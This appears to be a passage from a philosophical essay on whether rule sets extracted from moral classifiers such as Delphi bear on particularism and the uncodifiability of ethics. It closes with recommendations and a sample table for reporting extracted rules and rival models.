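The uncodifiability thesis is the claim that no rule set gives the right verdict in every case and explains those verdicts well enough to count as a code. If there were two adequate codes, each would be a counterexample, so non-uniqueness alone cannot support the thesis. Non-uniqueness might even be expected if ethics is codifiable, since consequentializing and similar procedures often turn one complete theory into another.

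But the rule sets an analyst extracts are members of a Rashomon set, and they need not belong to K. At a tolerance of 5%, the Rashomon set could contain a million rule sets that each fail on different cases, and K could still be empty. The size of the Rashomon set therefore does not show whether ethics can be codified. Even an exact code for Delphi would codify only Delphi's judgments, including its mistakes.

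The particularists' best reply is that an approximate fit to sampled cases is not a codification. Suppose a rule set matches a good judge on all 100 of 100 random cases. A rule set that failed on 3% of all cases would still do this about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the perfect score barely rules out a 3% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect score on 10,000 cases would rule out failure rates above about 0.03%, or one case in 3,333, but a rule with even that many exceptions holds only for the most part. Random samples also contain few of the unusual situations in which a code seems most likely to fail.

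Particularists can add that if Rules A and B both fit everything a good judge has decided, this fit cannot show that either rule is the source of the judge's skill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a further point that would apply even to a single rule that fitted perfectly. If the principle that killing is wrong except in self-defence always gave the right verdict, particularists would still hold that the features of each killing, rather than the principle, determined whether it was wrong.

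Generalists can admit that existing rule sets have exceptions without accepting that every future one will. When Agrawal and colleagues added enough exceptions and combinations to their list of principles for the Moral Machine, the list became as accurate as their network. McDowell needs the stronger claim that no finite list would ever be complete. Past failures of codes cannot establish this, nor can successful predictions establish that a code has no exceptions.

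Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge also answer the point about competence. They argue that a wise person can judge new situations reliably only if a finite number of features serve as reasons, and a finite number of others enable or defeat them in regular ways. Rival rule sets might then be partial descriptions of the same regularities. All eight functions in the consent example classify harm alone as wrong and harm with consent as permissible. What they share could help explain a judge's competence even if none of the eight were correct as a whole. However, which parts the rivals share depends on the tolerance.

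Particularists dispute the premise that wise people are so reliable. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) rejects McKeever and Ridge's argument and offers an explanation of how someone can know that a particular act is right that is compatible with particularism. Others describe moral wisdom as a broad skill that may fail in completely new situations. Such a skill would not require a complete set of principles. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far good judgment extends, and extracted rules are relevant to it only if the analyst tests them on new kinds of cases.

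A simple code might be useful even if particularism were true. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* raises the possibility that ordinary people would do better with one. Dancy rejects this, partly because he does not think of morality as a social device that people set up for a purpose. But an organisation that publishes rules for a moral classifier is setting up such a device. It can reasonably choose a rule set because people can understand it and check how it applies, as long as the organisation does not present its choice as a discovery about morality.

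### What a report of extracted rules should state

Marx and colleagues call for developers to report how far equally good models disagree, as does *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*. Black, Raghavan and Barocas add that developers should record the reasons for their choice and the limits on time, money and data that restricted their search. For extracted rules, such a report could be short. The table shows one for an analyst who has seen only the 100 cases and decides to publish Rule B.

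| Item | Entry for the consent example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Rule B summarizes the classifier's verdicts on 100 cases. The analyst does not claim that the classifier uses it or that it is morally correct. |
| Features | Harm, consent and deception, each marked yes or no |
| Tolerance | No errors allowed on the 100 cases |
| Search and rivals | An exhaustive search of all 256 functions of the three features found eight that fit, including Rule B. |
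| What the rivals share | All eight agree on the five sampled combinations, and all depend on consent. |
| Where they disagree | Acts with none of the features, and deception with consent, with or without harm |
| Reason for the choice | Rule B permits the solitary walk. This is a moral reason and not evidence about the classifier. |

If the rules are in ordinary language, the report should identify the executor that applied them and its instructions. If the analyst claims that the network uses the rules, the report should describe the interventions and the rival algorithms they ruled out. When an exhaustive search is impossible, the analyst should state how many alternatives the search examined and how it generated them. A limited search can miss most of the disagreement, as it did on the COMPAS data, so "no serious rivals found" means little without these details.

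If the analyst can still query the classifier about the disputed combinations, the report should include the outputs even if they refute the chosen rule.
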